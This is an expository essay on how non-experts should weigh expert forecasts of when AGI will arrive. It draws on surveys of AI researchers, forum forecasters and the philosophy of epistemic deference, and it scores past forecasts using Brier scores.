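# Deferring to experts on AI timelines: when trust is warranted, and whether surveyed researchers agree with the forums

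## What the question is and who answers it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some broad level of ability, usually one comparable to a human's across most intellectual work. AI researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and bloggers publish these forecasts, and people outside those groups have to act on them. A student may be choosing between a long medical training and a job that starts this year, a civil servant may be drafting a retraining law, and a trustee may be buying assets that mature in 2050. Few of them could model AI progress themselves, so they look up what better-informed people think.

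Published forecasts differ by most of a century. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance of the automation of every occupation by 2116. The next round, at the end of 2024, moved that date to 2098, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours concludes in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that no group of experts can settle the date and that each group has its own weaknesses.

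Alexander's 2027 and the survey's 2116 contradict each other less than they seem to, because they are forecasts of different events at different probabilities. Alexander sees a 25% chance by 2027, while 2116 is the survey's date for a 50% chance.

### What a timeline consists of

A timeline is a probability distribution over years. F(y) is the probability that AI has reached the stated level by the end of year y. F never decreases, and it need not reach 1, since a forecaster may think the event might never happen. The median, the number people usually quote, is the year in which F passes 0.5.

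Take two invented forecasters who both answer "2042" when a journalist asks for a date:

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2030 | 2042 | 2095 |
| Ben | 2038 | 2042 | 2047 |

Ada and Ben share a median, but the student and the trustee need the odds for other dates, and on those the two forecasts differ. Ada thinks there is a one in ten chance that the event will happen before the student would qualify in 2030, while Ben thinks this is so unlikely that the student can more or less ignore it. For the trustee, whose assets mature in 2050, Ben's forecast is the more dramatic one. He is over 90% sure that the event will have happened by then, while Ada puts the chance at not much above even.

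Published timelines tend to look more like Ada's, with a long tail on the late side. Alexander's forecast is 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Reporting this as "Alexander says 2034" leaves out the 25% chance he gives to 2027 or earlier and the 25% he gives to after 2045.

Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, which suits waiting times with a long tail), and averaged the curves to produce the survey's forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The averaged curve also mixes each respondent's own uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents. Its margin of error shrank between the 2022 and 2023 surveys because four times as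 many people answered, but Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents' forecasts had not moved closer together.

### The event in the forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at or above human level across most intellectual work, but more precise definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use for AGI and closely related terms. Some are based on economically valuable work, some on matching a well-educated adult in a set of cognitive tests, and one on a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

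The researcher surveys use two narrower terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Grace and colleagues define it, exists once machines working without human help could do every task "better and more cheaply" than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same idea to jobs, and is reached when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service. Both also concern feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist while nearly everyone still had a job. Respondents place the two dates decades apart, even though an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, which ought to put the dates close together.

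Summaries of the survey easily lose these details. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey question expressly excludes. They also give HLMI an older, less demanding definition, machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, but pair it with the date that Grace and colleagues obtained for every task. 80,000 Hours changes "better and more cheaply" to "better or more cheaply", which would include a machine that does every task cheaply but badly. Non-experts will usually learn about the survey from summaries like these, so it is worth checking the original question before comparing the survey's date with anyone else's.

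Sarma and colleagues are more useful when they distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Alexander forecasts both capability and use. His median for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, but he gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. The later event matters more to the civil servant with the retraining law.

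### Own views and borrowed ones

Alexander also says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. Deferring to someone means moving one's belief towards theirs because they hold it. Someone who changes their mind because they find an argument sound has learned from its author without deferring.

*Independent impressions* (Michael Aird, 2021) gives the vocabulary that many forecasters now use. An independent impression is what a person would believe if she set aside what other people believe. She may use their reasons, as far as she knows them, but not the fact that they hold the view. Her all-things-considered view also takes into account that they hold it and how trustworthy their judgement seems. According to the *Independent impression* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Rolf Nelson had earlier complained in a comment on the blog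 Overcoming Bias that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before she factored in everyone else's. Gregory Lewis later made the same distinction, between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered", according to the same entry.

The distinction matters when someone combines opinions. Suppose a researcher's own reading of the evidence suggests 2060, three colleagues she respects say 2035, and she settles on 2045. That may well be the better number for her own decisions. But if a pollster asks all four of them and she answers 2045, the poll counts her colleagues' views twice, because her answer already includes them.

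Alexander's forecast of 2034 rests partly on his own analysis and partly on trust in others, in proportions he may not know himself. His own arguments come mainly from the trend in how long a task AI systems can complete. Within the AI Futures Project, he sides with Eli Lifland's later dates over Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones for three reasons: he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation, he cannot fully follow an argument about computing power that Kokotajlo's dates seem to need, and he is making what he calls a cowardly concession to the outside view. Most published forecasts do not disclose whether they rely on trust in this way.

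### Who issues the forecasts

The largest body of evidence comes from surveys of people who publish at AI's main conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled them since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round, from 2024. These people know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

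Staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, see systems before the public does. Their leaders expect AGI within two to five years, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Portfolio reports that ESPAI probably includes too few of these employees, because their companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

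Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical. The Forecasting Research Institute asks superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public about AI in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented the panel's first results. The experts included computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel has since addressed AGI dates directly, in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

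Prediction platforms take forecasts from anyone who signs up. Metaculus pools its users' probabilities, and its main AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. 80,000 Hours suspects that people unusually interested in AI make up much of the Metaculus crowd. Other sites, such as Manifold, run markets in which users trade on the outcome.

The forums are LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites whose members have argued about advanced AI for many years. This report groups them with the specialist forecasters most read there, including the AI Futures Project and Samotsvety. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author of the AI Futures Project's month-by-month scenario, *AI 2027*. The project thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). Samotsvety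 is a team of highly successful superforecasters who have studied AI much more closely than most of their peers.

These groups overlap. Lifland has been a leader of Samotsvety and a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo used to work at a frontier laboratory, and Grace, who runs the survey of academic authors, also helped revive discussion of independent impressions on the forums. Agreement between two of these groups may therefore be partly due to people who belong to both.

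### Why the forecast is hard to test

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance of rain. We can check this for weather forecasts but not for AGI timelines, because AGI arrives once or not at all. Sarma and colleagues conclude that experts have no track record on this kind of prediction, even though they know AI systems well. Some forecasters do have track records on nearer-term and smaller questions about AI, but how far that skill carries over to timelines is disputed.

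Waiting to see whose forecast comes true helps less than one might hope. Suppose Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a sceptic gives it 2%, and the year ends without AGI. They gave that outcome probabilities of 75% and 98%, so an onlooker who began with equal confidence in the two should now favour the sceptic by only about 57 to 43. If AGI did arrive in time, the same onlooker should favour Alexander by about 93 to 7. Early forecasts can therefore be confirmed much faster than they can be discredited. Forecasters also revise their dates along the way, and some of these revisions are legitimate. If 2030 passes without the event Ada is forecasting and she learns nothing else, her median must move later than 2042 because she has ruled out the early years.

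Forecasts with late dates take longer than a career to check. A respondent who put FAOL at 2098 will probably not live to see whether the forecast was right, and a trader who bets on a distant date has money locked up until then. Respondents to the HLMI question also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a large enough war would void their forecasts rather than prove them wrong.

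The biggest difficulty is that people may disagree about when the event has happened. HLMI and FAOL concern what somebody could build, which nobody can observe directly. Prediction platforms avoid this problem by setting concrete conditions, but doing so changes the question. 80,000 Hours argues that the four conditions on Metaculus are too strict, because they include robotics, and also too lax, because a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

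People already disagree about whether AGI exists. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that his company's new model Astra might open the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. A month later the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it. The poll was small and its entry requirement was low, so the percentages deserve little weight. Still, if people given the same definition disagree about whether AGI already exists, no future date will settle every argument about who forecast it well.

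So the student, the civil servant and the trustee must decide whom to trust, and whether to trust anyone's date at all, without being able to look up who has been right about AGI before. They also need to know whether the surveyed researchers and the forum forecasters disagree when both are forecasting the same event. Which group a newcomer follows matters little if the two agree and reached their views separately, but it could move her forecast by decades if they disagree.

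## When a non-expert should trust an expert

Most of what anyone believes comes from other people. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) writes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor, though he has evidence for neither. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them.

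Hardwig thinks it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. In his formula, a non-expert, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim, p. B's reasons are about A. For example, B might know that A has spent years on the kind of inquiry that p requires, even if B could not carry out that inquiry, judge its quality or understand its results.

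Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe what one cannot check. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known. Hardwig finds this absurd. Someone who tried to work everything out for himself would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

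He concludes from this that laypeople may raise objections but must let the expert judge them, and may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to them. In his view, a patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up a little. The exceptions are objections about the expert's honesty or motives, such as that she has a stake in the outcome, refuses to admit a mistake, or gives in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test her arguments for themselves.

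Whether this applies to AI timelines depends on a condition that Hardwig states in a footnote. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained inquiry, whether or not her views are true. Her views are likely to be better than a layperson's whenever sustained inquiry is both necessary for answering the question and effective at answering it. Medical questions usually meet both conditions, but it is unclear whether inquiry is effective for predicting the date of AGI. Researchers who spend years training neural networks learn a great deal about what current systems cannot do, but perhaps not much about when systems will be able to do it. If so, Hardwig's argument gives the student from the previous section little reason to prefer a researcher's date to a well-read amateur's.

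Hardwig also allows for chains of trust, in which B trusts C's judgement of A. A student who adopts Scott Alexander's forecast, which rests partly on trust in Eli Lifland, is at the end of such a chain. The chain has to lead back to someone who has the evidence, and the student should want to know who that is.

Hardwig concedes that when experts disagree, a layperson who can't rank them must either suspend belief or decide what to believe on an admittedly nonrational basis. Suspending belief doesn't help the student much, because she still has to decide whether to start the medical degree this year.

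### Five ways to choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful that a novice who cannot judge a subject herself can justifiably trust one expert more than another. He compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use in a similar way: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

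Alexander and the AI Futures Project publish long arguments for their AI timelines, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts survey give years and probabilities, so a novice who relies on arguments will mostly hear from the forums. Goldman doubts that a novice can judge many expert arguments directly. Experts rely on what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot check, and an outsider is also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Even Alexander cannot follow all of Daniel Kokotajlo's argument.

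A novice can watch how well two experts answer each other's arguments. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never rebuts hers, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can produce without knowing much. This test only works between people who actually debate each other, so it doesn't count against the survey respondents that they never replied to Kokotajlo.

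Alexander trusts Lifland partly because the two tend to agree. Scientists often judge colleagues this way, by comparing their colleagues' opinions on a subject with their own. Goldman, using Philip Kitcher's term, calls this direct calibration. A novice cannot do it because she has no opinions about AI progress that she trusts enough to judge an expert by.

The surveys provide plenty of evidence about what other experts think, but their forecasts differ by decades. Goldman argues that when experts disagree, counting how many are on each side settles little. It matters more how reliable the experts on each side are and how independently they reached their views, since someone who merely repeats a colleague's opinion adds no evidence. Even if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, Goldman would not advise a novice to switch to their side.

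Credentials are easier to look up. According to Goldman, they show that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and basic facts. A paper at a leading AI venue shows roughly this for AI research. No university or professional body certifies anyone in forecasting AGI, and it is unclear what such a certification would test. Goldman distinguishes experts in a strong sense, who have many true beliefs about a field's main questions, from experts in a weak sense, who know the evidence and what prominent people make of it. Lifland, Katja Grace and a well-read sceptic could all be experts on AI timelines in the weak sense. A novice cannot tell from their credentials which of them, if any, is an expert in the strong sense.

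A novice can learn something from the experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The gap is a reason for caution, though it does not prove that money distorted the results, since companies may have chosen better drugs to study. The same caution applies to forecasts from the leaders of frontier laboratories. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because it is harder to detect and the other experts a novice might consult will share it.

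Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. In 2001 an ordinary person could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, outsiders can infer that she knows something they do not, especially if the question has so many possible answers that a guess would almost certainly be wrong.

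Nobody has such a track record on AGI itself, only on shorter-range questions. Goldman extends trust from proven experts to people they have trained or vouched for, but those people answer the same kind of question as the proven experts. To use his argument for AI timelines, a novice would have to extend trust from short-range questions to long-range ones, which is riskier.

The evidence that Goldman rates highest is therefore largely missing for AI timelines, and the rest is patchy. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a more recent and sceptical reply to his project, grants that he had good reasons for telling novices to assess the experts rather than the issue, since training gives experts such a large advantage, but doubts that novices will reliably reach better justified judgements. This pessimism seems about right for choosing the best timeline forecaster. But Goldman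 also asks whether a novice can justify giving one expert somewhat more credence than another, which is easier. Learning that a forecaster's company is raising money is a good reason to give his date a little less weight, even for someone with no idea what the right date is.

### Deference as a formula

"A little less weight" is vague, and probabilities make it possible to be more exact. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, begins with complete deference. Let H be a claim, and let P stand for a person's own credences, meaning her degrees of belief. She defers completely to an expert about H if, for every value of x,

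P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x.

When Elga's local weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, he does too. For an AI timeline, H is the claim that the event happens by the end of year y. Someone who defers completely for every y adopts the expert's whole distribution F(y), not just the median. The formula also applies to people who are unsure what the expert thinks. If the student thinks the expert's credence is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, her own should be 40%.

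The formula is hard to reconcile with Hardwig's claim that B's reasons for trusting A are evidence only that A knows what she is talking about, not evidence for p. A student whose confidence moves from 20% to 60% on hearing an expert's opinion is treating that opinion much like any other evidence. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this part of Hardwig's account but agrees with him that depending on experts is important.

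Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Also, no one can be certain that they have picked a good adviser.

A rough calculation shows how partial deference might work. Suppose the student starts with a credence of 20% in AGI by 2035 and hears a forecaster say 60%. She thinks there is a 70% chance that he knows what he is doing. If he does, she would adopt his number, and if not, she would stay at 20%. Her new credence is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If he had said 99.9%, she might have put the chance that he knows what he is doing at only 5% and ended up at about 24%. She changes her credence less after the more extreme forecast because it lowers her trust in the forecaster.

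The weather forecaster deserves deference for two separate reasons, that she has more information than Elga does and that she is good at drawing conclusions from it. Grundmann (2021), in a passage that appears in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), likewise describes epistemic superiority as the product of two independent factors, a person's evidence and her competence at reasoning. A person can easily have the evidence without the competence.

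Suppose a laboratory hopes to reach a milestone within five years, and about one in ten such hopes come true. The laboratory runs two independent tests, and each gives a result three times as likely if the milestone is within reach as if it is not. The odds start at 1:9. One good result raises them to 3:9 (25%), and two raise them to 9:9 (50%).

An insider has seen both test results but forgets how rarely such hopes come true, so she starts from even odds and arrives at 9:1. An outside analyst starts from the correct odds but has heard about only one of the tests.

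| | Results seen | Starting odds | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | both | 1:1 | 90% |
| Analyst | one | 1:9 | 25% |
| Analyst, after hearing of the other test | both | 1:9 | 50% |

Someone who defers to the insider because she has more evidence will believe 90%, while someone who defers to the analyst because she reasons better will believe 25%. The evidence supports 50%, so averaging their numbers, which gives 57.5%, is also wrong. The reliable way to reach 50% is to tell the analyst about the other test.

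Elga has a second formula for this kind of situation. He calls an adviser a guru if one defers to her judgement but has information that she lacks. If P′ stands for the guru's credences and X for the extra information, then

P(H | the guru's credences are P′) = P′(H | X).

In his example, he has secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, unaware of this, gives rain a 5% chance. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, not her 5%. Likewise, a reader who has heard about both of the laboratory's tests should treat the analyst as a guru and assign a probability of 50%, even though the analyst says 25%.

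Among people who forecast AI timelines, laboratory staff have better information and superforecasters may have better judgement. If a superforecaster's timeline predates an important result, a reader should try to work out how the superforecaster would have responded to it. In doing so, she risks mistaking her own reaction for the superforecaster's.

### Whether trust replaces one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski holds that once a person accepts someone as an authority, the authority's word should replace her own reasons. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) sets out this view in order to attack it. Zagzebski's model is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver has other reasons to consider, such as being in a hurry or the cost of a ticket, but does not weigh them. Zagzebski thinks a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if she conscientiously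 judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing that person than by working the matter out herself.

The main argument for replacement comes from Joseph Raz, who developed the idea for political authority. Suppose a listener makes up her own mind and then gives the authority's opinion some extra weight. When she ends up agreeing with the authority, she is wrong as often as the authority is. When she still disagrees, she is wrong as often as she always was, which is more often than the authority. She would therefore do better to agree every time. Zagzebski adds experiments with animals and people. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise, rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes.

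Lackey replies that the listener could do just as well without replacing her own reasons, by letting the authority's word outweigh them each time. The listener could do even better by following the authority except when she is certain that the authority is wrong. Zagzebski seems to need a similar exception. In her example, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life, and she allows that the patient may then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can only see that the advice is absurd by comparing it with what he already knows about pills. Lackey points out that this is the sort of weighing that replacement was supposed to rule out.

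Lackey is right against Raz, but her exception only helps people whose certainty is a reliable sign that they are right. If an authority answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a listener 60%, with independent errors, they will disagree on 44% of the questions, and the listener will be right in only 27% of those disagreements. If she can't tell which ones, Raz's advice is correct and she should never overrule the authority. She should overrule the authority only where she can pick out a set of cases in which she is right more than half the time. A layperson can surely do this with 4,000 pills, but she is much less likely to manage it when an expert says 2034 and she feels it must be later.

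The two views differ most when authorities conflict. If each authority's word replaces all the listener's other reasons, she has no reasons left for choosing between them. She can accept both and contradict herself, or withhold belief even if one has much better support, and Lackey finds neither option acceptable. Lackey instead treats experts as advisers whose testimony is evidence. The listener weighs it with everything else she knows, as jurors do when the prosecution and the defence each call an expert, so a disagreement between advisers gives her more evidence to consider.

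Elga's formula for complete deference does not resolve such conflicts either. A person can satisfy it for each of two experts separately and still not know what to believe after hearing both. Suppose two careful analysts each hear about one of the laboratory's tests, and each says 25%. If they heard about different tests, a reader who knows this should put the probability at 50%, higher than either analyst's estimate. If they heard about the same test, she should stay at 25%. She cannot decide between 25% and 50% without finding out what each analyst's estimate is based on.

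Lackey also thinks a good adviser is easier to find than a reliable authority, because a listener can see whether an adviser explains things clearly, keeps an open mind and can answer challenges. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda may know the diagnosis is true, but she could not answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey thinks she therefore should not have asserted it outright. An AI researcher who repeats a colleague's forecast to a journalist is in the same position. Asking a forecaster why the date is not ten years later can help show whether there is any reasoning behind it.

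A good answer does not show that the date is right, though. Lackey admits that a listener may be able to tell who is better at clarifying a subject but not who is more reliable. One of her examples is a hospital ethics consultant, whose job may be mostly to help people think. But the student needs a probability she can plan around, and some people who write very clearly about AI could still be bad at forecasting it.

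### Epistemic modesty

On the forums, deferring heavily to other people's judgement is called epistemic modesty. Gregory Lewis has defended it against *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Philosophers have a parallel debate about what to do when someone equally capable disagrees with you.

Elga gives probably the best argument for modesty. Two friends consider each other epistemic peers at judging horse races, meaning that each thinks the other is as likely as he is to be right if they disagree. They watch a finish, and one thinks Horse A won while the other thinks Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident that he was right, he could be just as confident in every later disagreement. After enough races he could conclude that he was the better judge without ever checking a result. That is absurd, so he should have been only 50%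 confident each time. Elga calls this the equal weight view.

People can easily make the same mistake about AI. If a forum member assumes that the surveyed researchers are wrong whenever they disagree with him, and then distrusts them because they are wrong so often, he has learned nothing about their judgement.

Critics object that equal weight would leave people with hardly any convictions, since capable people disagree about nearly every interesting question. They also object that one's own careful thinking would count for very little, with a weight of only one in a hundred for someone with 99 peers. Elga accepts this second consequence. If 99 equally good arithmeticians had independently got a different answer from his, he would be very confident that theirs was correct.

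He thinks people need not give up their convictions. Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about related issues: whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related issues, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion if they disagree, and does not count her as a peer. Under the equal weight view, Ann can then keep her opinion.

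Disagreement about AI timelines is more like disagreement about abortion than about arithmetic, because people with different dates also tend to disagree about related matters, such as whether the length of the tasks AI systems can complete will keep growing as it has. Each side can regard the other as wrong about those matters too, decline to treat its members as peers, and stay as confident as before. The equal weight view therefore does little to bring committed camps together. It gives a newcomer more reason to be modest than it gives people who have been arguing about AI for years, because she has no settled views on the related questions and so no such grounds for discounting anyone.

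Some opponents of modesty defend what Elga calls the right-reasons view, on which a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her conclusion and the peer who misjudged it should change his. There is something right about this, since at most one of them has read the evidence correctly and it seems odd to ask her to change her mind. But the view is not much use as advice, because both of them think they have read the evidence correctly, and if either could tell for certain who had, they would not need a rule about disagreement.

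A better argument from incentives is Goldman's point that a research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding. A reader who learned this about a field would have a good reason to depart from its consensus, even if she couldn't judge its science. But Goldman warns that novices will find such a bias hard to detect. It is also very easy to invent one, because anyone can think of a motive for a group whose predicted date she dislikes. It is a good idea for her to check whether she would have believed the same of a group whose date she liked.

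Modesty also creates a problem when people apply it to itself. Able philosophers reject it, so a modest person should apparently become less modest. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that views on which people should always give ground can produce incoherent advice about such cases. He defends a partial version, on which people should give ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. This looks a bit like special pleading, but the exception makes no practical difference to the student, since the disagreement she cares about is over AI.

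Even if novices should be modest, perhaps the experts they rely on should not be. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should aim to be epistemically autonomous in their domain, which means evaluating the evidence themselves where they can instead of relying on what others say. A forecaster can do this and still be modest by publishing her independent impression while basing her own decisions on her all-things-considered view. If enough forecasters did so, the student could decide how much weight to give each of them without having to guess how much they had borrowed from one another.

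## Whether anyone has shown skill at forecasting AI

Practice makes people much better at chess but does little for stockbrokers picking shares. Kahneman and Klein tried to explain the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had long studied experts with good intuitions, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had long studied how often intuitions are wrong. They were surprised to agree on most things, including two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that regularly go with a particular outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

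A nurse on a neonatal ward meets both conditions. Babies developing an infection tend to show small signs of it, and she soon learns from a blood test whether she read them correctly. Some nurses could spot infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. A share trader has no such cues to learn, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

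Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of being right. People without real skill can find their intuitions as compelling as skilled people find theirs, and they are especially overconfident when their evidence is weak and repetitive. A newcomer to AI timelines should therefore give little weight to how certain a forecaster sounds.

The same person can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

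AI researchers probably have fractionated expertise too, meaning they are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. People who train models run many experiments and see the results within hours or weeks, so they can learn what works. They get no such practice at predicting when AGI will arrive, and nobody knows which present-day signs, if any, would help them predict it.

Predicting next year's scores on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, is somewhere in between. Forecasters learn the result within about a year and can practise on many benchmarks.

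Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but their conditions also apply to part of what a forecaster does when she calculates a date for AGI from a trend. She has to decide which trend to extrapolate and how long it will last, and she has never had feedback on such decisions for AGI.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events for about fifteen years and published the results in 2005. As Kahneman and Klein summarise them, highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts, because they think long-term history is too hard to predict. Their example is that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that could have been female, and nobody could have worked out what the twentieth century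 would have been like in that case.

How well people have forecast AI progress is a better guide to whether experts can predict it than the failure of Tetlock's political experts. Those experts could have failed because they shared a bad method, and AI progress may be more regular than politics, so concluding from their record that AI experts will also fail seems a bit too strong.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

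In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed.

Many people took this to show that AI experts have no special knowledge of timelines. In 2016, however, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even without the error, the comparison would not have proved much, because it covered the dates people gave, not their accuracy, and two groups can give the same date when only one has good reasons for it.

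The failed predictions show that confident people have been wrong about human-level AI since the field's early decades, and are a reason to distrust a date that always seems to be about twenty years away. But a set of questions with known answers is much more useful for judging a particular forecaster today.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have answered such questions in several projects since 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year, the AI experts had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. Kahneman and Klein would expect this improvement from people who get feedback in a field they know.

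The larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons in 2022. They worked in teams and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers so far. Four of these concern how well AI would do on particular tests, and neither the superforecasters nor the specialists thought the actual results likely.

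| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The usual way to grade a forecast like the one about the olympiad is the Brier score. If p is the probability that someone gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

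Brier score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. The superforecasters' score for the olympiad is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the domain experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did very badly. If AI had missed the gold, the superforecasters would have scored about 0.0005 and the domain experts about 0.007, putting the superforecasters slightly ahead.

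Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has an 8.6% chance of happening expects a score of 0.086(1 − p)² + 0.914p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when she answers p = 0.086. But a single score is weak evidence of her skill. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, about one in 43 of the events she rates at 2.3% will happen, so researchers average scores over many questions.

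Although domain experts did better on AI, the institute found them about as accurate as superforecasters over all the resolved questions. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and expected far more carbon capture than took place, so they were not simply too cautious about technology. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

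Individual forecasters also did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which made these rules hard to beat. But the no-change rule would have done very badly on the four AI results in the table.

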